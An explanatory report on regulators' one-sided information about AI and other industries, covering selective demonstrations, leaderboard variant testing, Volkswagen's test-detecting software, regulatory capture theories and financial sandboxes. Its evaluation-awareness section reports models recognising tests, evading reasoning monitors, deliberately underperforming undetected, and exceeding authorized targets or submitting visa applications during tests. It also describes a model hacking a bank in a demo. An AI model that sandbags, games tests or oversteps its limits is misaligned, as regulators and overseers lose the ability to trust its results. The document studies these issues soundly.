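Now suppose the vendor records ten runs and shows officials one that succeeded. An unsafe tool passes at least once in ten runs with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, and a safe tool almost certainly does. The correct probability that the tool is safe is therefore 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.89), or 0.32, so the recording is almost worthless as evidence. Officials who think it was the only run will still put the probability at 0.67 and choose the light rule.

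| What officials see | Light rule chosen | Too lax | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| The vendor's best designed test | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| One unrehearsed run | 42.5% | 14% | 1.5% |
| One success out of ten runs, officials unaware of the others | 92.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| One success out of ten runs, officials aware of the others | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| All ten runs | 30% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

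Seeing one honest run roughly halves the regulator's mistakes, whereas taking one selected run at face value more than doubles them. In the last three rows, the vendor makes the same ten recordings, and only how much officials see or know about them varies. If officials saw all ten, they could tell safe tools from unsafe ones almost perfectly, assuming the runs are independent.

Even if the vendor picks from only three recordings, the correct figure is 0.47, which is too low for the light rule. Officials usually won't know how many recordings the vendor made, so they have to judge how common this kind of selection is. If some vendors choose from ten runs and the rest show the only run they made, then on these figures officials should accept a lone success only if they think fewer than about 31% of vendors choose from ten.

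AI developers have had a similar opportunity on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers don't choose the questions or the judges, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data by Singh and colleagues, found that they could test several private variants of a model at once without having to release them or say whose they were. Meta did this just before releasing its Llama 4 models, and a rival, Cohere, entered four private variants in the same period.

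A developer that publishes only its best score gains even if its variants are all equally good. If chance variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten identical variants will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of four about 10. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached first place on 4 March 2025, and uses simulations to argue that private testing could plausibly cause such rapid changes at the top. The shared date is only circumstantial evidence that this happened with those two models. Variants also differ in quality, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. But an official who sees only the winning score can't tell how much of it is due to luck without knowing how many variants the developer tried.

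### AI demonstrations in Washington

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-documented demonstrations of AI to legislators after the company released ChatGPT in late 2022. He showed the chatbot to more than 20 lawmakers at a breakfast in the Capitol, and by June 2023 he had discussed the technology with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023).

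On 15 May 2023, the evening before he testified to a Senate subcommittee, Altman spoke at a dinner for about 60 members of the House of Representatives. According to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2023), ChatGPT wrote a bill to name a post office after Ted Lieu, one of the two hosts, and then a speech. The other host, Mike Johnson, said the demonstrations "amazed a lot of members". One person in the room told KTVZ that they caused "much amusement". Because Altman ran the chatbot live, he had less chance to hide a failed run, and members could try the same product at home afterwards. The choice of task mattered more, because a chatbot that can draft a bill about a post office might still invent medical advice or write convincing fraud, and the exercise couldn't show how often.

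It is hard to say what the dinner changed. At the next day's hearing, senators discussed a national AI regulator, which Altman supported, but Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. When Altman next testified, in May 2025, he warned a mostly friendly Senate committee against ill-considered regulation that would slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). Johnson, now Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" but no legislation after AI executives met President Trump at the White House in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

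Altman had unusual access, but it is unclear whether it changed any law. Congress's inaction is not clear evidence that the demonstrations won OpenAI favours, because Congress had many other reasons not to act and Altman was asking for regulation in 2023. The practice has continued, and in July 2026 he was preparing to brief the administration and lawmakers on the next generation of models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026).

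No study appears to trace the wording of any AI rule to a demonstration. A researcher would need to know which officials saw which demonstrations and when, and would need drafts of the rule from before and after. Even then, officials might have made the change for other reasons.

Other demonstrations have shown officials how AI could cause harm. According to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing of 16 May 2023 by playing an AI-generated imitation of his voice. He went on to argue for restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought test tubes holding the ingredients for a potential pandemic to a White House briefing, having got the recipe from a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive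 order on AI called for stronger biological safeguards, which the Trump administration later revoked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the shared subject doesn't establish that the briefing shaped the order.

A firm can also demonstrate the danger of its own model. In June 2026 Anthropic showed Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, behind closed doors to Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. According to The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026), staff told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts, and it did. It then found and repaired the same flaw. Garbarino called the demonstration "scary", praised a recent order by Trump on AI and cyber threats, and backed a proposal from two House colleagues for federal AI regulation.

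This case supports the strongest reply to the worries above, which is that officials may know so little that even a selective demonstration leaves them better informed. Garbarino said that 95% of his colleagues don't understand what is going on in AI. House leaders invited Altman in 2023 to help educate members, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (Goba, 2023). They had also taken members to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a crash course, so members could learn about AI without relying on a company, but few universities could have shown them an unreleased model.

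The reply is more convincing for demonstrations of danger than for demonstrations of safety. If Mythos emptied the accounts in one of ten attempts, the nine hidden failures would hardly reassure a bank, because one success proves that the model can do it. But the regulator does need to know about the triage tool's hidden failures. Selecting the best run is therefore much less of a problem for a claim that a system can do something than for a claim that it does so reliably.

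Selected conditions can still exaggerate a danger. The bank in the demonstration might have been an easy target, and The News International did not report how well defended it was. However, other evidence about Mythos came from the internet company Cloudflare, which used it to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, according to R&D World. Companies like Cloudflare depend on Anthropic for access to Mythos, but they know their own systems and have little reason to overstate the number of bugs in them.

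The alarm over Mythos didn't clearly benefit its maker, Anthropic. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits the model with changing the White House's mind about safety testing, and reports that officials opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, and the company disabled them for all customers. A firm that demonstrates danger can't count on getting the response it wants, although an impressive attack advertises its product and strict rules may hurt its rivals more than the firm itself.

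The House demonstration is hard to credit with any of this because Trump signed the order that Garbarino praised on 2 June, more than three weeks before the press reported the session. *Five Things* (2026) reports that the White House had come within hours of signing an earlier version in May and then dropped it. This suggests that officials were arguing over more than what the model could do. Some government action has a different trigger. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that when Trump's new AI task force took its first action in October, a State Department spokesman attributed it to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

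Demonstrations of danger also leave out much of what a rule-maker needs. "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is," Garbarino said. He had learned that a model could rob a bank, but to write a rule he would also need to know what safeguards cost and whether they work. An official with those questions is likely to ask the people who gave the demonstration. Critics of the companies have given demonstrations too, including the one described in *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, and they also choose the task.

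### Products that recognize a test

A regulator can remove a firm's usual ways of selecting results by picking the task, setting the conditions and seeing every run, but the firm can still cheat if its product can detect the test. American regulators prescribed a fixed laboratory driving routine for testing car emissions. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized the routine from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

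Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions while they ran. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with instruments on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators said they wouldn't approve its next models without an explanation. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the deception, because the software would have recognized each of them.

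Engineers at Volkswagen wrote that software on purpose, but language models can come to recognize tests without anyone intending it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, describes the company's own tests of its newest models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the card's headline findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. According to Forkast, the outside evaluator Apollo Research had already found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when that model reasoned at length.

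This makes good results harder to interpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reported that the previous model, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The company built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so the test at least covered a failure that had really occurred. The fall to zero could mean that the model respects limits better, that it recognized it was being tested, or both. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

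OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result shows what the model can do but is little evidence of what it tends to do. This ability would still be a serious problem for a regulator whose rules apply only above some level of capability, because a low score would no longer show that a model is below that level.

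Developers mostly measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) explain that a low count is not reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. They cite tests by Britain's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, the newer version identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older one. Yet the newer version mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one.

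Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They trained an open model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then applied three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, without giving the methods any information about what the sign meant. None of the methods predicted the sign consistently better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) has more encouraging results on average. In all six models it covers, a simple classifier could use internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. But this shows only that the models process the two sets of prompts differently. A regulator would want to know whether a model recognized a particular test, and the section-sign experiment suggests that current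 tools can't reliably determine that.

The same experiment suggests that realistic tests may be harder for a model to recognize. The trained model produced its sign of recognizing a test on 99.7% of questions from a well-known multiple-choice exam, but on no more than 0.2% of tasks in two test suites that simulate an AI agent at work. It probably recognized some of those tasks without producing the sign, since the original model had mentioned being tested in 13.5% of its runs on one of the suites. Even so, a regulator that uses exam questions makes it easy for a model to recognize that it is being tested.

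It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Twenty-four could tell test transcripts from real ones better than chance, though none did as well as people. In a separate experiment on 35 models, the models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests with normal wording. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, as one would expect if models behave better when observed. But it was slightly lower still, at 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. Perhaps any hint that an answer has consequences makes these models more careful. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested barely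 changed its answers.

A test gives a regulator weaker evidence if an unsafe tool can recognize it even some of the time. Suppose that an unsafe triage tool recognizes a test run 40% of the time and then passes as often as a safe one. Its pass rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A single honest pass would then raise the probability that the tool is safe to only 0.45, instead of 0.67, and the regulator should keep the strict rule. Ten runs would still help a great deal if whether the tool recognizes one run is independent of whether it recognizes the others. But if all ten contain the same clue, the tool will recognize all of them or none, and nine more passes will add little.

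Observing a model in ordinary use would be the nearest equivalent of driving the Volkswagens on the road. OpenAI did something close to this when it simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A regulator couldn't easily repeat the simulation, because OpenAI holds the records of those tasks.

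## How one-sided information differs from capture, and how to detect each

Suppose the health regulator chooses the light rule for triage tools, and the tools turn out to need full checking. Critics will probably say the industry has captured the regulator. They may be right, but officials who saw results only from the vendor's best hospitals could have made the same choice in good faith. The remedy depends on the cause. A ban on gifts and job offers won't help officials who never saw the failed trials, and showing the trials to officials who hope to work for the vendor may not help either, because they may ignore them.

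Writers on regulation use the word "capture" for several different mechanisms, and some of them involve no wrongdoing by anyone.

### Capture by reward

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it mostly serves them. A few firms each have a lot at stake in a rule and will organize to influence it, while each of millions of consumers has too little at stake to bother.

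Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled how a firm might get an agency to act on its behalf. Legislators want to know a firm's true costs but lack the time and expertise to find out, so they rely on an agency that sometimes finds hard evidence. The agency can't invent evidence, but it can pretend to have found none. If the firm's costs are low, proof of this would reduce what the firm is allowed to earn, so the firm will reward the agency for hiding it. Laffont and Tirole consider cash bribes uncommon, and the more usual rewards are jobs after government service, friendships, restraint in publicly criticizing the agency, and campaign money for politicians with power over the agency.

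The legislature's best defence in this model is to reduce what the firm gains from the agency's silence, for example by letting it keep less of any saving it makes. The firm then has less reason to cut costs. The threat of capture can therefore make regulation worse even if no official takes a reward.

The US Minerals Management Service collected royalties from companies that extracted oil and gas under federal leases. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes an investigation by the agency's parent department, which found that staff had accepted food, drink and lodging from the industry in violation of ethics rules. To show capture, an investigator would also have to show that the gifts changed the agency's decisions.

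### Soft capture

A regulator may come to rely on a firm's information even if the firm offers it nothing else. Agrell and Gautier (2010) explain this in *A theory of soft capture* with a model of a government, a regulator and a firm. The government buys something from the firm without knowing what it costs to produce, and pays the regulator for a report on the cost. The government can see whether the regulator delivered a report, but not how accurate the report is or who prepared it.

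An invented example shows the incentives. A health ministry wants to buy the triage tool for some number of hospitals. It values each extra hospital at 10 minus the number already covered, so each is worth a little less than the one before. The vendor's cost per hospital is either 2 or 3, with equal probability, and only the vendor knows which.

A vendor with a cost of 2 can claim a cost of 3 and keep the difference of 1 per hospital. It will report its true cost only if the ministry lets it earn as much by doing so. The ministry can limit this profit only by ordering less from any vendor that claims a cost of 3, and it will cut the order further if it suspects that the vendor's cost is really 2. It can use a report on the vendor's costs to judge when to suspect this.

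| What the ministry relies on | Expected profit of a vendor whose cost is 2 |
|---|---|
| No report | 6 |
| The regulator's own study, which is right 80% of the time | 3.75 |
| The vendor's study, right 60% of the time, which the ministry mistakes for the regulator's | 4.5 |
| The vendor's study, right 60% of the time, which the ministry recognizes as the vendor's | 5.83 |

Suppose a study costs the regulator 0.3 and the ministry pays it 0.3 for a report. If the regulator does its own study, it breaks even. If it forwards the vendor's study, which is free, it keeps the whole fee. The vendor's profit also rises, from 3.75 to at least 4.5. Neither has to promise the other anything, so an investigator looking for a corrupt deal would find none.

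The vendor would prefer that there were no report, and supplies one only because the regulator would otherwise do its own study. Agrell and Gautier conclude that a regulator's expertise is valuable even when the regulator seldom uses it, because a firm facing a more capable regulator must provide more accurate information to prevent an investigation.

The ministry could try to fix the problem by paying only for reports that turn out to be right, which in this model it can eventually tell from the contract the vendor accepts. The regulator's chance of being right rises from 60% to 80% if it does its own study, so the bonus must be at least 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, to make the study worth doing. The ministry would pay that bonus 80% of the time, at an expected cost of 1.2, but the study is worth only 0.56 to the ministry. The vendor's study is worth 0.04, far less than the 0.3 fee, so the ministry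 would do better to have no regulator.

The answer depends on the numbers. If the vendor's study were right 75% of the time, it would be worth 0.33, slightly more than the fee, while the expected cost of getting the regulator to do its own study would rise to 4.8. The ministry would then knowingly tolerate soft capture. If the vendor's study were right only 60% of the time but the regulator could do its own for 0.05, the expected cost would be 0.2, and independence would be worth paying for. These calculations leave out bribes, but Agrell and Gautier point out that once the government pays for accuracy, the firm has a reason to bribe the regulator not to investigate, which makes independence more expensive.

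The model assumes that nobody can punish a regulator for a poor report and that the government hears from no one else. A rival vendor that told the ministry what such tools really cost would make soft capture harder.

Agrell and Gautier's examples include Sweden's energy regulator, which oversaw 180 electricity distributors. In 2001 it endorsed a voluntary code on service quality that the industry's association had written. Parliament later pressed for independent rules, but the regulator's 2005 proposal still drew on the code's structure and payment amounts. In the United States, the workplace safety agency relied on an industry consultants' estimate that a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. Both cases fit the model but don't prove it, since the Swedish officials may have thought the industry's code was good.

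### Volume, trust and free help

A regulator can also have too much information. In the United States, a court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer a serious objection. This helps firms that gain control by submitting large volumes of information, which Wendy Wagner described in 2010 as information capture. Officials who can't check everything before a deadline may accept the firms' own summaries. *Holding Tight to the Reigns in Harnessing Industry Influence* (Wagner, 2016) cites a 2003 case in which a federal appeals court ruled for industry because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not adequately answered industry's concerns about cost. After a ruling like that, officials have good reason to give way on a technical point that they lack the resources to investigate.

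James Kwak, a law professor, describes what he calls cultural capture in a chapter on the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that officials are more easily persuaded by people they see as similar to themselves, of higher status, or in the same social circles. A financial regulator might accept a banker's view of risk for these reasons while sincerely believing they were persuaded by the argument.

Reiss describes a case at the US aviation regulator in which an inspector reportedly warned in 2003 about fatigue cracks in Southwest Airlines planes, but nothing happened because the official in charge of maintenance inspections was close to the airline's senior managers. Agency staff also told the airline about inspections in advance. It is hard to know whether the officials trusted their friends' judgement or, worse, were doing them favours. Laffont and Tirole would count the friendship itself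 as a reward.

Lobbying can also work as a subsidy. In 2006 Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research and drafting that the legislators' staff have no time for. In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler apply the idea to legislators who challenge agency decisions, which takes a lot of work and brings them little reward. A legislator might care equally about the triage tool's errors and its effect on waiting times. If the vendor offers 50 hours of free research on waiting times and nobody offers any on errors, the legislator's office will probably have much more to say about waiting times.

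### Telling the mechanisms apart

In principle, a researcher could distinguish these mechanisms by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether officials' decisions change.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What would suggest that it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Informational bias | Give officials the evidence that firms withheld | They make the same decision |
| Capture by reward | Remove the prospect of jobs, gifts and political help | Officials with nothing to gain decide as the others did |
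| Soft capture | Pay for a study that the regulator must do itself | Its findings match the firm's |
| Information capture | Give officials time and staff to check every submission | They find nothing that would change the rule |
| Cultural capture | Have an outsider make the firm's argument | Officials find it just as convincing |
| Subsidy | Withdraw the firm's free help | Officials work just as hard on the same issues |

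If officials see a firm's failed trials and still choose a light rule, missing information doesn't fully explain their choice. Capture becomes more likely, and someone should ask whether rewards or friendships influenced them. But they might also have a good reason for the rule, such as a shortage of clinicians.

Governments rarely run experiments like these, but real events sometimes resemble them. The EPA's amnesty for chemical companies suddenly gave the agency much of the evidence that firms had held back. A researcher could check whether the agency then tightened its rules on the chemicals with the worst results. If the results justified tighter rules and the agency didn't adopt them, something other than a lack of information was probably holding it back.

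The mechanisms also reinforce one another. An official who hopes to work for the vendor has another reason not to pay for an independent study, and an official who admires the vendor's engineers may not see the need for one.

### The case for close ties

Reiss argues that people who call a close relationship between a regulator and firms "capture" condemn it before anyone has checked whether it does harm. Her main example is a set of programmes that let airlines and their staff report safety problems to the aviation regulator without being punished, except in cases such as criminal behaviour. The regulator made agreements with 73 carriers between 1990 and 2009, and the programmes produced about 900,000 reports. Fatal accidents on commercial carriers are extremely rare, and the regulator had no other way to learn much of what was in the reports, though a cynic could call the programmes a gift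 to the airlines. Reiss doesn't claim that the programmes made flying safer, because many other things changed over the same period.

The agency that ran these programmes also ignored the cracks in Southwest's planes. Its close ties to airlines brought it information through the programmes, but stopped it from acting on information about the cracks. Airlines also have an unusually strong interest in safety because a crash can ruin them, whereas a triage vendor may never hear that its tool delayed treatment for a heart patient.

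Tai (2016), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, makes a different argument for letting industry take part in rulemaking. Firms pay for studies partly because the studies can change a rule, so a regulator that shuts firms out reduces their influence but also loses the studies. Tai would instead start with a rule that is too strict and let firms argue it down towards the right level. One way is to appoint agency heads who are tough on industry. Another is to pass a law with a harsh default that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline, as in a 1984 US law on hazardous waste. In three case studies, Tai finds that starting further from the industry's wishes led firms to provide more information and resulted in a final rule that they liked less.

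Wagner doubts that the extra information would be worth having. Officials would still have to check it, and she cites a review of twelve regulations in which the initial cost estimates were at least double the actual costs in eleven. Firms might also skip the agency and spend their money on lawsuits or lobbying Congress. She and Tai also disagree about the US securities regulator's 2014 rule on money market funds. After the regulator took a tough starting position, the explanation published with the rule was much longer and cited industry comments repeatedly. Tai counts this as a sign of more information, while Wagner says a longer document isn't necessarily better informed.

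Tai's strategy also seems to conflict with Gailmard and Patty's argument that industry will share what it knows only with officials whose preferences are close to its own. Both can be right, because an official's preferences matter most when nobody can check a firm's claims. A firm with verifiable evidence can use it to avoid a harsh default whatever the official's preferences. A regulator should therefore be able to take a tough line on the triage tool's error rate, which trials can measure, but may need a friendlier relationship with the vendor to learn whether it would leave the market.

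### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, believe that capture is a real threat but that many claims of it suffer from "a lack of solid or thorough evidence". Carpenter complains that people often allege capture whenever they dislike a rule. The two propose a stricter standard, under which anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

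1. Say what rule would have served the public interest, in enough detail that others can dispute it.
2. Show that the actual rule moved away from that one and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry acted to bring about the move, and meant to.

The first step is the hardest for AI because it requires knowing how often a system fails and what safeguards cost, which are the facts the regulator lacked. The third step separates capture from informational bias. If a vendor ran its trials in unusually good hospitals without intending to mislead, the resulting rule might be just as lax, but the vendor wouldn't have captured the regulator.

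Agreement between a rule and an industry's wishes is weak evidence that the regulator is biased. Suppose 30 of 100 triage tools are safe enough for the light rule, and an honest regulator misjudges 10% of the safe tools and 10% of the unsafe ones. It gives the light rule to 27 safe tools and 7 unsafe ones. Every vendor wanted the light rule, so all 34 decisions match the industry's wishes, yet 27 of them are right. The regulator's mistakes favour vendors 7 to 3, but only because there are more unsafe tools to misjudge. To detect a bias, a researcher would have to compare the error rate for safe tools with the error rate for unsafe ones.

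A bad outcome doesn't prove capture either. In April 2011, part of a Southwest plane's fuselage tore open in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Investigators found no apparent wrongdoing, although the airline's history with its regulator had made capture an obvious suspicion. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulator had all believed that this part of the plane couldn't fail in that way, according to Reiss.

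### What happens to public comments

Most research on US rulemaking measures influence, which is easier to observe than capture. Researchers compare a proposed rule with the final version and check whose comments the changes match. Their results come from fields such as the environment and finance, where agencies have issued far more rules than they have on AI.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that businesses, but not other commenters, influenced the content of final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the commenters. Some earlier studies had found no such advantage. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) used 40 rules and 1,444 comments to show that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying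 attention to a rule.

Business comments might succeed because they are more useful. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Most comments seem to inform rather than threaten. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, by Libgober and Rashin, covers 300 comments on 30 financial rules, and few of the comments threatened to involve the courts or Congress. However, officials may worry about a lawsuit from a large bank even if its lawyers don't mention one.

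Agencies often discuss a comment without acting on it. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues summarize it, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that an agency cites its most likely opponents to show a court that it considered their objections, and then does what it had planned. A researcher who used citations to measure industry's influence would therefore overestimate it.

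*DOCKET* (2026) gives a similar figure from a different method. An AI model classified 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a comment and a provision the agency had changed or added. In 13.8% of pairs, the final rule adopted specific wording from the comment, and in another 15.8% it addressed the commenter's concern in the agency's own words. In the other 70%, the agency had rejected the suggestion or the rule showed no sign of the comment's influence. Because the sample left out provisions that stayed the same, the success rate for all comments is probably lower.

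Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, matched 70,075 comments to 12,243 individual legal obligations, such as deadlines or emissions limits, that the EPA had proposed. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that drew at least five commenters, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But among obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Controversial rules may change more whether or not officials listen to the comments. Obligations with at least one opponent were no more likely to change than those with at least one supporter.

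Fan and Yao could match comments to only 684 of the obligations, but the agency revised more than 6,000. Unless the matching missed many comments, at least 88% of the revisions concerned obligations that nobody had commented on. Change is normal in rulemaking, and Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, reports that an even smaller share survives unchanged than Fan and Yao's data show. A change that suits an industry is therefore weak evidence of the industry's influence, because the agency might have made it anyway.

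### Lobbying the White House

Companies that fail to persuade an agency can try again at the White House. Before most important US rules take effect, the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the final draft. It will meet any group that asks, and it keeps a public log of the meetings. OMB can delay a rule indefinitely, so agencies usually make the changes it requests, even though it can't formally order them to.

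*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee 2015) studied all 1,526 final rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups had lobbied on only 126 of them. For those 126, plagiarism-detection software compared the draft that went into the review with the rule that came out, and on average 18.4% of the text was different. Because groups choose which rules to lobby on, Haeder and Yackee modelled that choice before estimating how lobbying related to the amount of change. They also scored the importance of each change by hand, and their conclusions held.

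| One more of these | Extra change in the text, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Interest group lobbying on the rule | 0.6 |
| Professional lobbying firm | 1.9 |
| Meeting with only industry groups present | 2.3 |
| Meeting with only public interest groups present | 5.0, not statistically significant |

Haeder and Yackee conclude that industry lobbying is associated with more change when nobody opposes it, and that public interest groups don't seem to have the same influence. The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the estimate for public interest groups, though more than twice as large as industry's, is so imprecise that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 11. The estimate therefore doesn't show that OMB listens less to public interest groups than to companies.

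Industry's clearest advantage is that it turns up more often. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports the advocacy group's own 2011 count, in which 65% of participants in lobbying meetings at OIRA represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. The group also reads Haeder and Yackee's results as further evidence that OIRA is biased against regulation. But Haeder and Yackee mainly measure how much rules changed, and they leave to later research whether the changes made rules stricter or weaker. They also caution that the link between lobbying and change may not be causal.

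One of their examples shows why a successful request isn't proof of capture. During OMB's review of a rule on ozone-depleting substances in medicines, a lobbying group asked for a delay for a widely used asthma drug, and the final rule allowed an extra year. The delay suited the drug's maker but may also have suited patients who relied on it. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to say what the right date was and why.

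All these studies start with a draft that an agency has already written. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, argues that interest groups often have important influence before that draft exists, when they can shape a proposal or stop an agency from making one. If triage vendors persuade officials at this stage that full checking is impractical, the agency will propose only spot checks. The vendors will have nothing to object to, the final rule will match the proposal, and a researcher who compares the two will find no sign of industry influence.

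## What financial regulators learned from sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox brings firms and officials together at this early stage, sometimes before the regulator has a rule to propose. A firm can benefit from a sandbox even if the regulator learns nothing from it, although supporters expect both sides to gain.

Suppose the health regulator ran a sandbox for triage tools. The vendor benefits if its tool reaches hospitals sooner, investors take more interest, or it spends less on lawyers. The regulator learns only if officials find out something that could improve their rules, such as how often nurses overrule the tool on a busy night. The vendor may profit if officials learn the wrong lesson. If a test at one excellent hospital convinces them that spot checks are enough everywhere, sales will rise, and the sandbox would look like a success in a study that measured sales.

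Financial regulators have the longest experience with sandboxes, and more than 50 countries have set one up. Researchers have mostly measured what happened to the firms.

### From application to exit in the UK sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, announced its sandbox in 2015 and admitted the first firms in November 2016. McKee and Troullinou point out in *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (2022) that the FCA has a legal mandate to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, and that the sandbox is one of its main tools for doing so. So from the start, the FCA wanted to help new firms enter the market as well as learn about them.

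Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, studied the first five groups of firms, which entered between 2016 and 2019. A firm went through four steps:

1. **Application.** The firm had to show that its product was a genuine innovation that could benefit UK consumers, and that it needed the FCA's help. It also needed a test plan and a way to compensate customers if something went wrong.
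2. **Selection.** The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants. It publishes the names of the firms it accepts but not of those it rejects.
3. **Testing.** A case officer helped the firm design the test, obtain authorisation and understand the rules. The firm then tried its product on a limited market for about six months and reported regularly to the FCA.
4. **Exit.** The firm submitted a final report and could apply for permanent authorisation.

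The FCA has since dropped the fixed application windows. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation* lists AI among the technologies behind much of the current demand.

A sandbox test gives officials more control than a demonstration does. The case officer has a say in the test plan, and regular reports make it harder for the firm to show only its best results. But the firm still chooses the product, collects the results and writes the final report.

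A short test also reveals little about rare harms. Suppose a product seriously harms one customer in 1,000 each year, and 500 customers use it for six months. There is a 78% chance that none of them will be seriously harmed. If the firm then sells the product to a million people, the product will seriously harm about 1,000 of them a year.

### What happened to the firms

Firms that enter a sandbox differ from firms that don't, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. Cornelli and colleagues instead compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later, assuming that the exact date of entry had little to do with a firm's prospects.

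They found that firms raised 15% more capital after entry, which they estimated at about $700,000 over two years. A firm's chance of raising money in any given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about 50% over the average of 6.1%. The effect was strongest in the first year and faded after about two. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same results. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still in business in early 2022, compared with 60% of the similar firms.

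Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helps because investors know little about young financial firms and are reassured that a regulator is watching. The gains were larger for younger firms and for money from investors who were foreign or new to the firm. They were about half as large if the chief executive had a legal background, which suggests that the case officers' legal advice helped. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which Cornelli and colleagues don't rule out, that investors treat admission as a stamp of approval.

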